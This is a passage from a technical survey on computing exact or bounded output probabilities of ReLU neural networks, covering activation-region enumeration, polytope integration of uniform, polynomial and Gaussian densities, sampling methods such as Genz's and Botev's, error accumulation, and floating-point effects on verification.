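| SIS6 | 3 × 8 | 6 | 284 | 4.6 | wrong result | 3.0 |
| LunarLander | 2 × 64 | 8 | 734 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 36.5 |
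| Stanford Bunny | 3 × 16 | 3 | 31,168 | 5.2 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
| ACAS Xu | 6 × 50 | 5 | 39,835 | 8.0 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 |
| TaxiNet | 4 × 256, 2 × 16, 1 × 8 | 2 | 280,217 | 77.6 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Rejoin | 2 × 256 | 8 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

Yarbrough and colleagues advertise a speed-up of more than 150 times for Hyperlyve, based on a comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. The speed-up over RPM on the same network is about 44 times, and running in parallel on 64 cores could account for all of it. On the three networks with the fewest regions, one of the older programs was faster than Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve's advantage is clearest on the large networks. It needed about 0.2 milliseconds per region on ACAS Xu and 0.15 on Rejoin, whereas RPM needed about 9 milliseconds per region on ACAS Xu.

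RPM gives a wrong result on SIS6 because the boundaries all pass through one point. Hyperlyve allows for networks with this property because they are common in stability proofs.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how long the enumeration will take. LunarLander has 8 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 734 regions within its input set. Gaines and Bi trained a network of the same size to predict California house prices, and gave up the enumeration after 8 million regions. Part of the difference is that they searched the whole input space rather than a bounded part of it.

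### Tracking edges instead of regions

Neighbouring regions share edges and vertices, so methods that treat each region separately repeat a lot of work. In an unbounded arrangement with d inputs, 2^(d−1) regions meet at each edge. With 8 inputs, a region-based method would compute the same new vertex 128 times. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, avoids this by storing only the vertices and edges. The algorithm starts with those of the input box and carries out five steps for each neuron:

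1. Run the network on all vertices.
2. Record the sign of the neuron's preactivation at each one.
3. Pick out the edges whose two ends have opposite signs.
4. Add a new vertex where the preactivation reaches zero, and cut the edge in two there.
5. Connect new vertices that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

Step 4 needs no LP because the preactivation changes linearly along an edge. If it is −1 at one end and 3 at the other, the new vertex lies a quarter of the way from the first end to the second. In step 5, every face that the new boundary cuts has exactly two cut edges, so the program connects the new vertices on those two edges. It identifies the faces by comparing the edges' sign lists, which contain one sign per neuron.

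These are simple operations on large tables of numbers, which suit a graphics processor (GPU). The running time is in principle proportional to the number of vertices, although Berzins's implementation is slightly slower because it sorts the faces. On a consumer GPU, the implementation produced millions of vertices and edges in seconds for networks with four hidden layers of 10 to 40 neurons. For networks with two inputs, it was on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam, an earlier program that splits regions.

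Memory is the main limit. Berzins considers the method impractical above 8 inputs even for small networks. With d inputs, the input box alone has 2^d vertices, although a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) would have only d + 1.

The method also assumes that no boundary passes through an existing vertex. The two-input example violates this assumption because both of its first-layer boundaries run through corners of the square. A slightly different box would avoid the problem.

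Computing a probability also requires finding the regions from the edges, because the integrals run over regions. An edge's sign list has a zero for each boundary that the edge lies on, while a region's list has no zeros, so replacing the zeros with plus or minus in every possible way gives the regions around the edge. Berzins reports that this takes a lot of extra time and memory, with up to about 100 million entries to store and group in some of the tests.

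### Searching only for the target set

A region that never maps into the target set contributes nothing to the probability, so a program can skip it and still get an exact result. If bounds on the remaining layers show that no point of a star can reach the target, the program can drop the star and all the regions inside it before processing those layers. In the two-input example with target f > 1/2, it can drop the bottom and left triangles after the first layer because f is at most 0 there. When failures are rare, dropping stars may avoid most of the computation.

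When stars are dropped, the masses of the remaining regions no longer add up to 1, so their sum can't be used to check for missing regions. A program can restore this check by also integrating over each dropped star, which takes one integral per star instead of one for every region inside it.

A walk is harder to restrict in this way. RPM can compute the part of each region that maps into the target, but it generally still has to visit every region, because the inputs that reach the target may form several separate pieces. Vincent and Schwager identify one exception, which is when the network is continuous and invertible with a continuous inverse. A target in one piece then comes from inputs in one piece, so a walk that starts among those inputs need not continue past any region that misses the target.

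One test used a 2-input network that predicts the next state of an oscillator. The network has 248 regions, which were used to confirm that it is invertible. Ten copies chained together predict ten steps ahead. This chain is also invertible and has 33,946 regions, but the restricted walk visited only 2,735 of them, which cut the time from 16 minutes to one.

Most networks in probability problems aren't invertible, since an invertible network needs as many outputs as inputs and can't be constant on any region. In the one-input network from the first section, the output is at least 1/2 when x ≤ 1/8 and when x ≥ 3/4, but stays below 1/2 throughout the region between x = 1/4 and x = 1/2. A restricted walk would stop at that region and report a probability of 1/8 or 1/4, depending on where it started, instead of 3/8.

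## How is the mass of one region computed when the density is uniform or polynomial?

Enumeration produces a list of inequalities for each region, and the target set adds a few more. The remaining task is to integrate the input density over the resulting polytope. If the density is uniform on the input box, this integral is the polytope's volume divided by the box's.

### Volume by triangulation

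There is a simple volume formula for a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or their counterpart in higher dimensions. A simplex with vertices v₀, …, v_d has volume

|det(v₁ − v₀, …, v_d − v₀)| / d!.

For any other polytope, a program takes three steps:

1. Find the vertices. At a vertex, at least d of the inequalities hold with equality. Solving d such equations gives a candidate point, which is a vertex if it satisfies all the other inequalities.
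2. Cut the polytope into simplices. One way is to pick a vertex, cut up every facet that doesn't contain it, and join each piece to that vertex.
3. Add up the volumes of the simplices.

In the two-input example, the part of the top triangle where f > 1/2 is defined by x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2. Its boundary lines intersect at the vertices (1/2, 1), (1, 1) and (3/4, 3/4). Subtracting (1, 1) from the other two vertices gives the vectors (−1/2, 0) and (−1/4, −1/4). The area is half their determinant of 1/8, which is 1/16, as before.

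The number of simplices rises steeply with the input dimension d. Regions have at most about 2d facets on average, and a box has 2d, so a box is a reasonable guide to a typical region. A box has 2^d vertices, and the method in step 2 cuts it into d! simplices.

| Input dimension | Vertices of a box | Simplices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

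Better triangulations exist (67 simplices are enough for the five-dimensional box), but the number of simplices still grows quickly with dimension. If all 39,835 regions of the five-input ACAS Xu network in the previous section were boxes, computing their volumes would take about 4.8 million small determinants, which a computer can evaluate in seconds. With ten inputs, a single region could need almost as many. No known exact method avoids such growth for every polytope, because computing volumes is hard in general.

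### Integrating a polynomial over a simplex

Now let the density in the two-input example be 4x₁x₂, so that each input independently has density 2x. This puts more probability near the corner (1, 1), where f is largest. The density varies within each piece, but it is a polynomial, and polynomials can be integrated exactly over simplices.

The standard simplex consists of all points u with non-negative coordinates that add up to at most 1. On it,

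∫ u₁^a₁ ⋯ u_d^a_d du = a₁! ⋯ a_d! / (d + a₁ + ⋯ + a_d)!.

Any other simplex, with vertices v₀, …, v_d, is the image of the standard simplex under the affine map x = v₀ + Bu, where the columns of B are v₁ − v₀, …, v_d − v₀. Xu and Lee (2022) note that this map extends integration results from the standard simplex to any other. The program substitutes x = v₀ + Bu into the polynomial, integrates term by term, and multiplies by |det B|.

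In the right triangle, f exceeds 1/2 on the smaller triangle with vertices (1, 3/4), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 1). Starting from the first vertex, x₁ = 1 − u₁/4 and x₂ = 3/4 + u₂/4, and |det B| = 1/16. The density becomes

4x₁x₂ = 3 − (3/4)u₁ + u₂ − (1/4)u₁u₂.

The integrals of 1, u₁, u₂ and u₁u₂ over the standard triangle are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/24. The total is 49/32, and multiplying by 1/16 gives a mass of 49/512.

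*Simple Formula for Integration of Polynomials on a Simplex* (Lasserre, 2021) replaces the separate integrals for a polynomial of degree t with t function evaluations, one for each degree from 1 to t. On the standard simplex in d dimensions, the formula first multiplies the coefficient of each term x₁^a₁ ⋯ x_d^a_d by a₁! ⋯ a_d!. It then evaluates the sum of the terms of each degree j at the point whose coordinates all equal ξⱼ, where ξⱼ^j = 1/((d + 1) ⋯ (d + j)). The integral is the sum of these values and the constant term, divided by d!.

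In the example, ξ₁ = 1/3, so the degree-1 terms give −1/4 + 1/3 = 1/12. The degree-2 term gives −1/48, because ξ₂² = 1/12. The result is again (3 + 1/12 − 1/48)/2 = 49/32.

The program LattE integrale uses another route, which *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra* (2011) describes. It rewrites the polynomial as a sum of powers of linear forms, meaning expressions such as x₁ + x₂. Here 4x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)². If a linear form takes the values p, q and r at the corners of a triangle with area A, the integral of its square is

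(A/6)(p² + q² + r² + pq + pr + qr).

On the piece of the top triangle, A = 1/16. The form x₁ + x₂ takes the values 3/2, 2 and 3/2, so the second bracket is 67/4. The form x₁ − x₂ takes the values −1/2, 0 and 0, so that bracket is 1/4. The mass is therefore (1/96)(67/4 − 1/4) = 11/64.

Adding the two pieces gives

P(f > 1/2) = 49/512 + 11/64 = 137/512,

or about 0.268. Under the uniform density it was 3/32, or about 0.094.

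### Skipping the triangulation

Some formulas integrate over a polytope without cutting it up. *Integration on a convex polytope* (Lasserre, 1998) reduces the integral of a homogeneous function, one whose terms all have the same degree, to integrals over the polytope's facets. For degree t, the formula multiplies each facet's integral by the signed distance from the origin to the facet's plane, adds the results, and divides the sum by d + t.

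For the piece in the right triangle, the side x₁ = 1 contributes 7/8. The side x₂ = 3/4 contributes −3/4 times 21/32, or −63/128. The side x₁ = x₂ lies on a line through the origin, so it contributes nothing. Dividing the sum, 49/128, by 2 + 2 gives 49/512 again.

LattE also has a method that adds up one term for each vertex. *Decomposition Methods for Nonlinear Optimization and Data Mining* (2016) demonstrates it by integrating x over the unit square. The plain vertex formula divides by zero here because x doesn't change along the vertical sides. Replacing x with x + εy, for a small ε, avoids this. Two of the four terms are then −1/(6ε) and (1 + ε)³/(6ε). These become very large as ε shrinks, but they nearly cancel, and the sum of all four terms approaches the correct value of 1/2. Symbolic or exact arithmetic can handle this cancellation, but floating-point arithmetic can lose most of the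 result's correct digits.

### When the answer is an exact fraction

LattE computes with fractions, so it has no rounding error. It can do this because, as *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex* (2008) points out, the integral of a polynomial with rational coefficients over a simplex with rational vertices is always rational. A ReLU network's floating-point weights are also rational, since each is a whole number times a power of two. The regions' inequalities therefore have rational coefficients, and their vertices, which solve linear equations, are rational too. If the target set and the density also have rational coefficients, the output probability is a rational number, such as 137/512.

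For a deep network, the numerator and denominator could have hundreds of digits, which makes the arithmetic slow. Evaluating the same formulas in floating point introduces only rounding error.

A high-degree density is a separate difficulty. *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex* proves that integrating general polynomials is hard even over one simplex, but efficient if the degree stays fixed as the dimension grows. When the inputs are independent, the degree often grows with the dimension. If each of ten such inputs has the density 6x(1 − x), the joint density has degree 20 and expands into 1,024 terms.

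### The distribution function of a whole network

Kofnov and colleagues combine triangulation and Lasserre's 2021 formula in a theorem about ReLU networks. Suppose the input density is a polynomial φᵢ on each of finitely many simplices that fill a box. Then

P(f(X) ≤ y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₛ ∫ φᵢ(x) dx.

As before, the sum runs over the density's pieces (i) and the network's regions (j). The program now also triangulates the part of each intersection where f(x) ≤ y, and each integral is over one of the resulting simplices (s). The density's value may jump from one of its pieces to the next.

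Plotting the distribution function requires many values of y, each with its own cuts, but changing y only affects regions where f takes values both above and below y. Every other region contributes either its whole mass or nothing.

One test used the Iris data, which contain measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The network had three layers of 12 ReLU neurons and a final linear layer with one score per species. Its inputs were sepal length and width, scaled between 0 and 1, with Beta(2, 2) and Beta(3, 2) distributions. These have the densities 6x(1 − x) and 12x²(1 − x), so if the inputs are independent, the joint density is a polynomial of degree 5.

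Kofnov and colleagues computed the distribution function of the score for the species Setosa at 100 points, and the curve coincided with one estimated from 100,000 random samples. With that many samples, the standard error is at most 0.0016, so the agreement rules out a large mistake but can't confirm the third decimal place. They also estimated the output density from differences between the computed values, and this estimate followed the histogram of the samples more closely than one from a standard smoothing method.

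### Bounds for other densities and activations

If the density isn't a polynomial, Kofnov and colleagues enclose it between two functions that are, φ_low ≤ φ ≤ φ_up. Constants on small simplices are enough. They combine this with the two ReLU networks described earlier, g₁ ≤ f ≤ g₂, to get

∫ φ_low(x) dx over g₂(x) ≤ y ≤ P(f(X) ≤ y) ≤ ∫ φ_up(x) dx over g₁(x) ≤ y.

The outer integrals are computed exactly, so the bounds are guaranteed up to rounding error. The bounds need not run from 0 to 1 as a distribution function does, because φ_low integrates to less than 1 and φ_up to more than 1. The upper bound is capped at 1.

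In the two-input example, the density 4x₁x₂ ranges from 9/4 to 4 on the piece in the right triangle and from 2 to 4 on the piece in the top triangle. Multiplying these bounds by the areas of the pieces and adding the results puts P(f > 1/2) between 0.195 and 0.375. Splitting each triangle into four equal ones narrows this to between 0.229 and 0.315. Halving the gap in this example takes four times as many triangles, and with d inputs the corresponding split produces 2^d times as many simplices.

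The outer networks g₁ and g₂ come from replacing each smooth activation with straight segments. Where the activation is convex, chords lie above the curve and tangents lie below it, and the reverse holds where it is concave. Kofnov and colleagues tried this on a tanh version of the Iris network, using ten segments for each convex or concave stretch, and both outer networks were almost indistinguishable from the original. The final version of their paper requires activations that are continuous, monotonic and piecewise twice continuously differentiable.

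### Why 100 million samples can miss the bounds

Kofnov and colleagues also tested the bounds on networks for three data sets. The ReLU network for Diabetes had layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and Gaussian noise affected one input in each test case. For Iris and Wine, they used the networks and set-up of Krapf and colleagues, who treated some input values as missing, generated replacements with a statistical program, and fitted a smooth density to the replacements. These densities are mixtures of Gaussians in one to three inputs, so the method has to bound them within a box.

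Kofnov and colleagues checked whether two estimates lay between the bounds at each point of a grid of output values. One estimate came from 100 million random samples and the other from the method of Krapf and colleagues. The grid had 20 points for Diabetes and 8,000 for the others. The last two columns give the average share of grid points at which each estimate fell outside the bounds.

| Data | Values treated as missing | Random inputs | Test cases | Mean gap between bounds | Sampling outside | Krapf and colleagues outside |
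|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | – | 1 | 73 | 0.013 | 35% | 90% |
| Iris | 25% | 1 | 25 | 0.010 | 14% | 20% |
| Iris | 25% | 2 | 10 | 0.012 | 10% | 19% |
| Iris | 50% | 1 | 20 | 0.055 | 4% | 6% |
| Iris | 50% | 2 | 23 | 0.047 | 12% | 16% |
| Iris | 50% | 3 | 8 | 0.069 | 10% | 14% |
| Wine | 25% | 1 | 32 | 0.020 | 13% | 21% |
| Wine | 25% | 2 | 8 | 0.009 | 15% | 23% |
| Wine | 25% | 3 | 2 | 0.00008 | 17% | 31% |
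| Wine | 50% | 1 | 27 | 0.076 | 9% | 13% |
| Wine | 50% | 2 | 21 | 0.042 | 13% | 16% |
| Wine | 50% | 3 | 13 | 0.066 | 7% | 10% |

These shares include every estimate outside the bounds, however small its error, so they can make sampling look worse than it is. With 100 million samples, the standard error is at most 0.00005. But the bounds are very tight where the distribution function is flat, as in its tails, so even a tiny error there puts the estimate outside them. Suppose the true value is 1 in 10 billion and the bounds are within 10% of it. Almost every run of 100 million samples will have no hits, so the estimate will be 0, which is outside the bounds but off by only 1 in 10 billion.

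Where the bounds are wide, sampling is much more precise. For Wine with half the values missing and one random input, the average gap between the bounds is 0.076, while a 95% confidence interval from the samples is at most 0.0002 wide. The bounds are useful because they are guaranteed and because they are precise in the tails, but sampling gives a better estimate near the middle of the distribution.

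### Constants on small cells

Krapf and colleagues also triangulate every region, but then split each simplex into b^d smaller ones of equal volume. They replace the density on each small simplex with the average of its values at the vertices, and multiply that average by the volume to get the simplex's mass. To build a histogram of the output, they add all of this mass to the bin that contains the image of the simplex's centre.

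Their averaging rule can be very accurate. Applied to the two pieces of the example without further splitting, it gives 0.2682, compared with the exact 0.2676. The smallest and largest densities on the same pieces gave bounds of 0.195 and 0.375. The rule happens to be exact on the top piece, so the example overstates its general accuracy. Unlike the bounds, the average gives no indication of its error.

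Krapf and colleagues compared the output densities with simulated ones in 26 tests on 13 data sets, using the L1 distance, which is the total area between two density curves. In every test, their method had a smaller distance than three approximate methods, including one that treats every neuron's output as Gaussian. Its distances ranged from 0.012 to 0.304. Half the L1 distance is the largest error in the probability of any set of outputs, so in the worst test a probability could be off by up to 15 percentage points. Some of that distance may be noise in the simulation.

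Kofnov and colleagues prove that polynomial densities can pass through a network exactly, and 137/512 is a small example. They say this refutes Krapf and colleagues, who in their reading conclude from an appendix lemma that it is impossible. In their main text, however, Krapf and colleagues rule out a closed form only for arbitrary densities, such as those without an analytical formula, and they present the lemma as a proof that the piecewise-constant approximation converges.

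Kofnov and colleagues raise a stronger objection: nobody can tell when the grid is fine enough without knowing the true output distribution. A proof of convergence doesn't show that any particular grid is fine enough, but the error can still be bounded. A program can bound how far the constants are from the known input density. The remaining error comes from cells whose images straddle the edge of a bin, and it can't exceed the total mass of those cells.

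## Is the result still exact when the input is Gaussian?

With a Gaussian input, the sum over activation regions is still exact, but most of its terms are integrals with no closed form. The standard methods approximate these integrals by random sampling.

### Integrals without a formula

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Φ has no elementary formula, but software computes it to about 16 digits almost instantly. If the inputs are independent and the region is a box, the region mass is a product of differences such as Φ(b) − Φ(a). But activation regions are rarely boxes, and a slanted side makes the integration limits for one input depend on the value of another.

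Suppose the inputs in the two-input example are independent Gaussians with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. They can now fall outside the unit square, so the four triangles become four unbounded wedges, each with probability 1/4. We can write the inputs as x₁ = (1 + z₁)/2 and x₂ = (1 + z₂)/2, where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal.

In the top wedge, f exceeds 1/2 when z₁ + z₂ > 1 and z₁ ≤ z₂. The sum and difference of z₁ and z₂ are independent, so the probability of this piece is (1 − Φ(1/√2)) × 1/2, or about 0.120.

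In the right wedge, the conditions are z₂ > 1/2 and z₁ − z₂ > 0. These two quantities have correlation −1/√2, so the probability doesn't factorise. With φ now denoting the standard normal density, it is

∫ φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)) dt, over all t > 1/2.

An integral like this generally needs numerical integration, but here a symmetry gives the answer, which is useful for checking the numerical methods. Both variables exceed 1/2 with probability (1 − Φ(1/2))² ≈ 0.0952, and z₁ is the larger of the two half the time, so the mass is about 0.0476. Adding the two pieces gives P(f > 1/2) ≈ 0.167. If the two inputs had different standard deviations, the symmetry would fail and the top piece would no longer factorise.

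### Turning regions into orthants

Chaudhari and Moura change variables so that every region has the same simple shape. For a given activation pattern, they stack the formulas for all hidden preactivations into one vector, C̄x + d̄. An affine map of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so if the input is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the stacked vector is Gaussian with mean C̄μ + d̄ and covariance C̄ΣC̄ᵀ.

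The pattern fixes the sign of every entry, so the region mass is the probability that a Gaussian vector lands in one orthant, the higher-dimensional version of a quadrant. For a mixture of Gaussians, the program computes this probability for each component and takes the weighted average. To include a target set, it appends the outputs to the vector and gives them their own limits.

This helps when a network has fewer neurons than inputs. For an image with 784 pixels and a network with 48 hidden neurons, it replaces a 784-dimensional integral with a 48-dimensional one. For an ACAS Xu network, it would replace a 5-dimensional integral with a 300-dimensional one.

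Chaudhari and Moura also state that the output is a mixture of truncated Gaussians, with one component for each region and each part of the input mixture. This is correct where the region's affine map is one-to-one, but a network with fewer outputs than inputs has no such regions. In the right wedge, where z₁ > |z₂|, the output equals z₂, so its density is proportional to φ(t)(1 − Φ(|t|)), which isn't a truncated Gaussian. Their truncated formula would give a probability of 0.077 for the piece above 1/2 instead of 0.048. Their orthant formula for the output density doesn't have this problem.

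### More neurons than inputs

The orthant formula requires an invertible covariance matrix. With more neurons than inputs, the matrix is always singular because some entries of the vector are exact combinations of others. In the right wedge, for example, the output is the first preactivation minus the second. The probability still exists, but the usual density formula divides by the determinant, which is zero.

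The network in Chaudhari and Moura's main test has 2 inputs and 12 hidden neurons, so it always has this problem. They suggest two remedies:

- Rewrite the vector in terms of fewer independent variables, using the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix or a generalised Cholesky factor. This is exact, but it turns the orthant back into a polytope with at most as many dimensions as the input.
- Keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which treats all the entries as independent. They report that this works reasonably well in practice.

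The paper doesn't specify which remedy produced its results. The diagonal approximation can be far off. In the two-input example, it gives 0.060 for the top piece, which is half the true value, and 0.077 for the right one. It also gives 0.060 for the bottom wedge, where f is never positive. Its total is 0.197, while the true total is 0.167.

The same difficulty occurs in optimisation under uncertainty, where a few random quantities can produce many linear constraints. *Properties and Calculation of Singular Normal Distributions* (Henrion and Szantai, 2005) shows how to rewrite a singular normal probability as a sum of regular ones if the constraints satisfy a rank condition. Without that condition, the distribution function may have jumps.

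### Testing the orthant formulas

Chaudhari and Moura added Gaussian noise to two test points and computed the probability of every activation pattern of the 12-neuron network. The results agreed closely with a million simulated trials.

Larger networks have too many patterns for this, so the paper proposes an algorithm that looks only for the likely ones. It goes through the layers and computes each neuron's probability of being active, which requires only Φ. If that probability is close to 0 or 1, it fixes the neuron's state. Otherwise it tries both states, for up to ten neurons per layer. From the second layer on, the probabilities are approximate because the algorithm uses the full Gaussian instead of the part that matches the neuron states in earlier layers.

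The algorithm was tested on a network with three layers of 16 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, with the images of each digit modelled as one Gaussian. The strictest setting branches only on neurons whose probability of being active is between 0.4 and 0.6. With that setting, the list contained the activation patterns of 1% to 16% of the test images, depending on the digit. With the loosest setting, between 0.1 and 0.9, it covered all the images for four digits and 63% to 85% for the other six. A probability summed over such a list can therefore miss a large part of the total, and the algorithm gives no bound on how much.

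They also used it on networks with 32 neurons per layer to study how strongly the affine maps stretch noisy inputs. The resulting distributions were close to those from 2,000 simulated trials.

### Sampling one variable at a time

The usual way to compute a Gaussian probability under linear constraints is a method that Alan Genz published in 1992. Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, explains how it works. The program first rotates the coordinates so that the first constraint involves only the first variable, the second constraint only the first two, and so on. Each draw then takes four steps:

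1. Compute the probability that the first variable lies within its limits.
2. Draw a value for it from the normal distribution restricted to those limits.
3. Put this value into the next constraint, which gives limits for the next variable, and repeat.
4. Multiply all the probabilities.

The average over many draws is an unbiased estimate, and the spread of the results gives its estimated error.

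For the right wedge, sampling starts with z₂, which exceeds 1/2 with probability 0.3085. If the draw from that range gives z₂ = 1, then z₁ must exceed 1, which has probability 0.1587, and the product of the two probabilities is 0.0490. Across all draws, the product lies between 0 and 0.0952, with a mean of 0.0476. Plain Monte Carlo records only a hit or a miss per draw, so it needs about 60 times as many draws for the same precision.

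When there are more constraints than variables, several of them limit the last variable. If those limits contradict each other, the draw contributes zero.

R's mvtnorm package uses this method by default. According to its manual, *Multivariate Normal and t Distributions* (Genz, Bretz and colleagues, 2026), it accepts up to 1,000 variables and singular covariance matrices. The program uses evenly spread points with some randomisation, so the answer depends slightly on the random seed. It returns the probability with an estimate of the absolute error. The default settings are an absolute error target of 0.001, no relative error target, and a maximum of 25,000 points.

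The package also has a non-random method by Miwa, Hayter and Kuriki, which is very accurate but slow. In *New Numerical Algorithm for Multivariate Normal Probabilities in Package mvtnorm*, Mi, Miwa and Hothorn (2009) timed it at 90 seconds for one nine-variable probability, compared with less than half a second for Genz's method. Miwa's method also doesn't accept singular matrices, so it can't be used for most regions in orthant form.

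Genz's method can greatly underestimate its own error. Botev warns that the estimated variance may be tiny when the true variance is huge. This can happen when most of the probability comes from draws that almost never occur. A run without any of these draws underestimates the probability, yet its results look consistent.

### Steering the draws

Genz's method draws each variable without accounting for later constraints. In the right wedge it often draws a large z₂, which leaves z₁ little room. Botev's method shifts the mean of each normal distribution to avoid such draws, and multiplies every result by a correction factor that keeps the estimate unbiased. It chooses the shifts that make the largest possible result as small as possible, hence the name minimax tilting. This problem has a single solution that standard solvers can find.

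For the right wedge, the best shift moves the mean of z₂ from 0 to about −1.43. This lowers the largest possible result from 0.0952 to 0.0497, and the standard deviation of one result from 58% of the mean to about 8%.

Botev compared the two methods on a series of test problems with 10,000 points each. These are the estimated relative errors for one family of problems:

| Variables | Probability | Genz | Botev |
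|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁸ | 37% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | no meaningful result | 0.06% |

With five variables, as in ACAS Xu, Genz's method was already accurate enough for most purposes. Botev's method matters more with many random inputs or extremely small masses.

It also gives a guaranteed upper bound. An average can't exceed the largest possible value, so the true probability in the right wedge is at most 0.0497. Botev derives a guaranteed lower bound too, using a simpler distribution with independent variables. The two bounds are 5% apart for the 50-variable problem in the table, but they differ by a factor of ten for a 250-variable problem from another family.

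Botev also lists a worst-case relative error based on these bounds, but the formula seems to lack a square root. If results lie between 0 and U and have mean p, their variance is at most p(U − p), so the relative standard error from n independent draws is at most √((U/p − 1)/n). This gives 0.23% for the 50-variable problem, but Botev lists 0.05%, which is lower than even the estimated error of 0.06%.

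Botev also assumes that there are no more constraints than variables, although each constraint may have both a lower and an upper limit. A bounded region satisfies this only if its facets form parallel pairs, as in a box, and most activation regions don't. Dropping the surplus constraints enlarges the region, so the upper bound remains valid but the lower bound doesn't.

### How errors add up

In the ACAS Xu network with 39,835 regions, small errors in the region masses can add up to a large one. If each mass is off by up to 0.001, the errors could add up to almost 40. If they are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, they partly cancel, but their sum still has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average region mass is only 0.000025, so even an estimate of 0 for a region would usually be within the 0.001 tolerance. Actual errors are often much smaller than the tolerance,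 because mvtnorm always uses a minimum number of points.

Relative errors are easier to control. All masses are positive, so if each one is within 1% of its true value, the sum is too. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1%, and the regions have equal masses, the relative error of the sum is about 0.005%. Independence requires fresh random numbers for each region, because a program that restarts from the same seed every time may make similar errors in similar regions.

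Tightening an absolute tolerance may not improve the estimate of a tiny probability. Mi and colleagues tested Genz's method on a ten-variable probability that is exactly 1/11!, or about 2.51 × 10⁻⁸. With tolerances of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the estimates were 2.38, 2.32 and 2.67 × 10⁻⁸. All three were 5% to 7% off but still within tolerance, because even the tightest tolerance was about 40 times as large as the true probability.

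Probabilities this small occur in safety analysis. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) considers a car with learned cruise control that follows another car. The probability that it gets too close within ten time steps, and stays too close for the next five, is between 3.37 and 3.41 in a billion. The default tolerance of 0.001 is about 300,000 times as large.

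Checking that all region masses add up to 1 doesn't catch such errors. If the program missed a failure probability of 9 in a million altogether, the total would still be 0.99999.

### Three meanings of "exact"

Papers in this field use "exact" in at least three senses.

A decomposition is exact if its regions cover every possible input once and the affine map on each region is correct, regardless of the input density. The "exact" mode of StarV, by Tran and colleagues, is exact in this sense because it follows every path through the network, but its truncated Gaussian inputs still require numerical integration.

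Exact arithmetic involves no rounding, so a polynomial density can give an answer such as the fraction 137/512. The Gaussian answer is generally not a fraction, so a computer can give only finitely many of its digits, and careless arithmetic can lose even those. For example, Φ(10) − Φ(9) is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, but both terms round to 1 in double precision, so the computed difference is 0. The equivalent expression Φ(−9) − Φ(−10) gives the right value.

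A certified error bound is a guaranteed interval for the probability. Botev's upper and lower bounds give such an interval, apart from rounding, and so do the polynomial bounds of Kofnov and colleagues. The error that mvtnorm reports is a statistical estimate, so it isn't a certified bound. The sampling in BaB-prob also gives statistical confidence rather than certainty.

For Gaussian inputs, enumeration combined with Genz's method is exact only in the first sense. It is still much better than plain sampling for rare events, because enumeration finds the regions where failures occur, however unlikely they are.

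### The deployed network is a different function

A deployed network computes in floating point, which rounds after every operation, so it only approximates the piecewise affine function that the analysis assumes. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel of an image by at most a millionth. No neuron changed state, so the output should have changed linearly, but it fluctuated irregularly. The fluctuations also differed between five implementations of the same convolution on CPUs and GPUs.

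They used this to contradict MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to either prove a property or find a counterexample. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. Then they found the allowed change that came closest to altering it, and added tiny random perturbations until rounding errors changed the classification. For each implementation, they found images that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out.

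In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploit a complete verifier's rounding errors, so that the robustness it computes differs from their actual robustness. Enumeration programs also use floating-point solvers, so a network designed to mislead them could make them miss a region.

Rounding in the deployed network usually does less harm to a probability than to a proof. One bad input refutes a proof, but a probability changes only by the mass of the inputs whose outputs cross the target's boundary. If the deployed network's output is always within δ of f(x), then

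P(f(X) > 1/2 + δ) ≤ P(deployed output > 1/2) ≤ P(f(X) > 1/2 − δ).

In the two-input example with δ = 10⁻⁶, the outer probabilities differ by about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Gaussian inputs are unbounded and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so in practice δ applies only within a large box. The probability that an input falls outside the box widens the bounds.

Point masses are the exception. If an implementation returned −10⁻⁹ instead of 0 in the left wedge, P(f ≥ 0) would drop by 25 percentage points.

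## How fast does the number of regions grow?

The running time of an exact calculation is roughly proportional to the number of activation regions. For a network with one hidden layer, a simple formula gives this number. With more layers, the number depends on the weights, and the largest possible number is far higher than in ordinary networks.

### One hidden layer

Each first-layer neuron switches on at a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. The hyperplanes of n neurons cut the d-dimensional input space into regions. R(n, d) is the number of these regions when the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that shifting them slightly doesn't change the count. Randomly drawn weights and biases satisfy this condition with probability 1.

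Suppose n − 1 hyperplanes are in place and one more is added. The new hyperplane is itself a space with d − 1 dimensions, and the old ones cut it into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old cell in two, so

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

For example, two crossing lines cut the plane into four cells. A third line crosses both and so consists of three pieces, which brings the total to 4 + 3 = 7. Binomial coefficients follow the same rule, and the solution is

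R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ⋯ + C(n, d),

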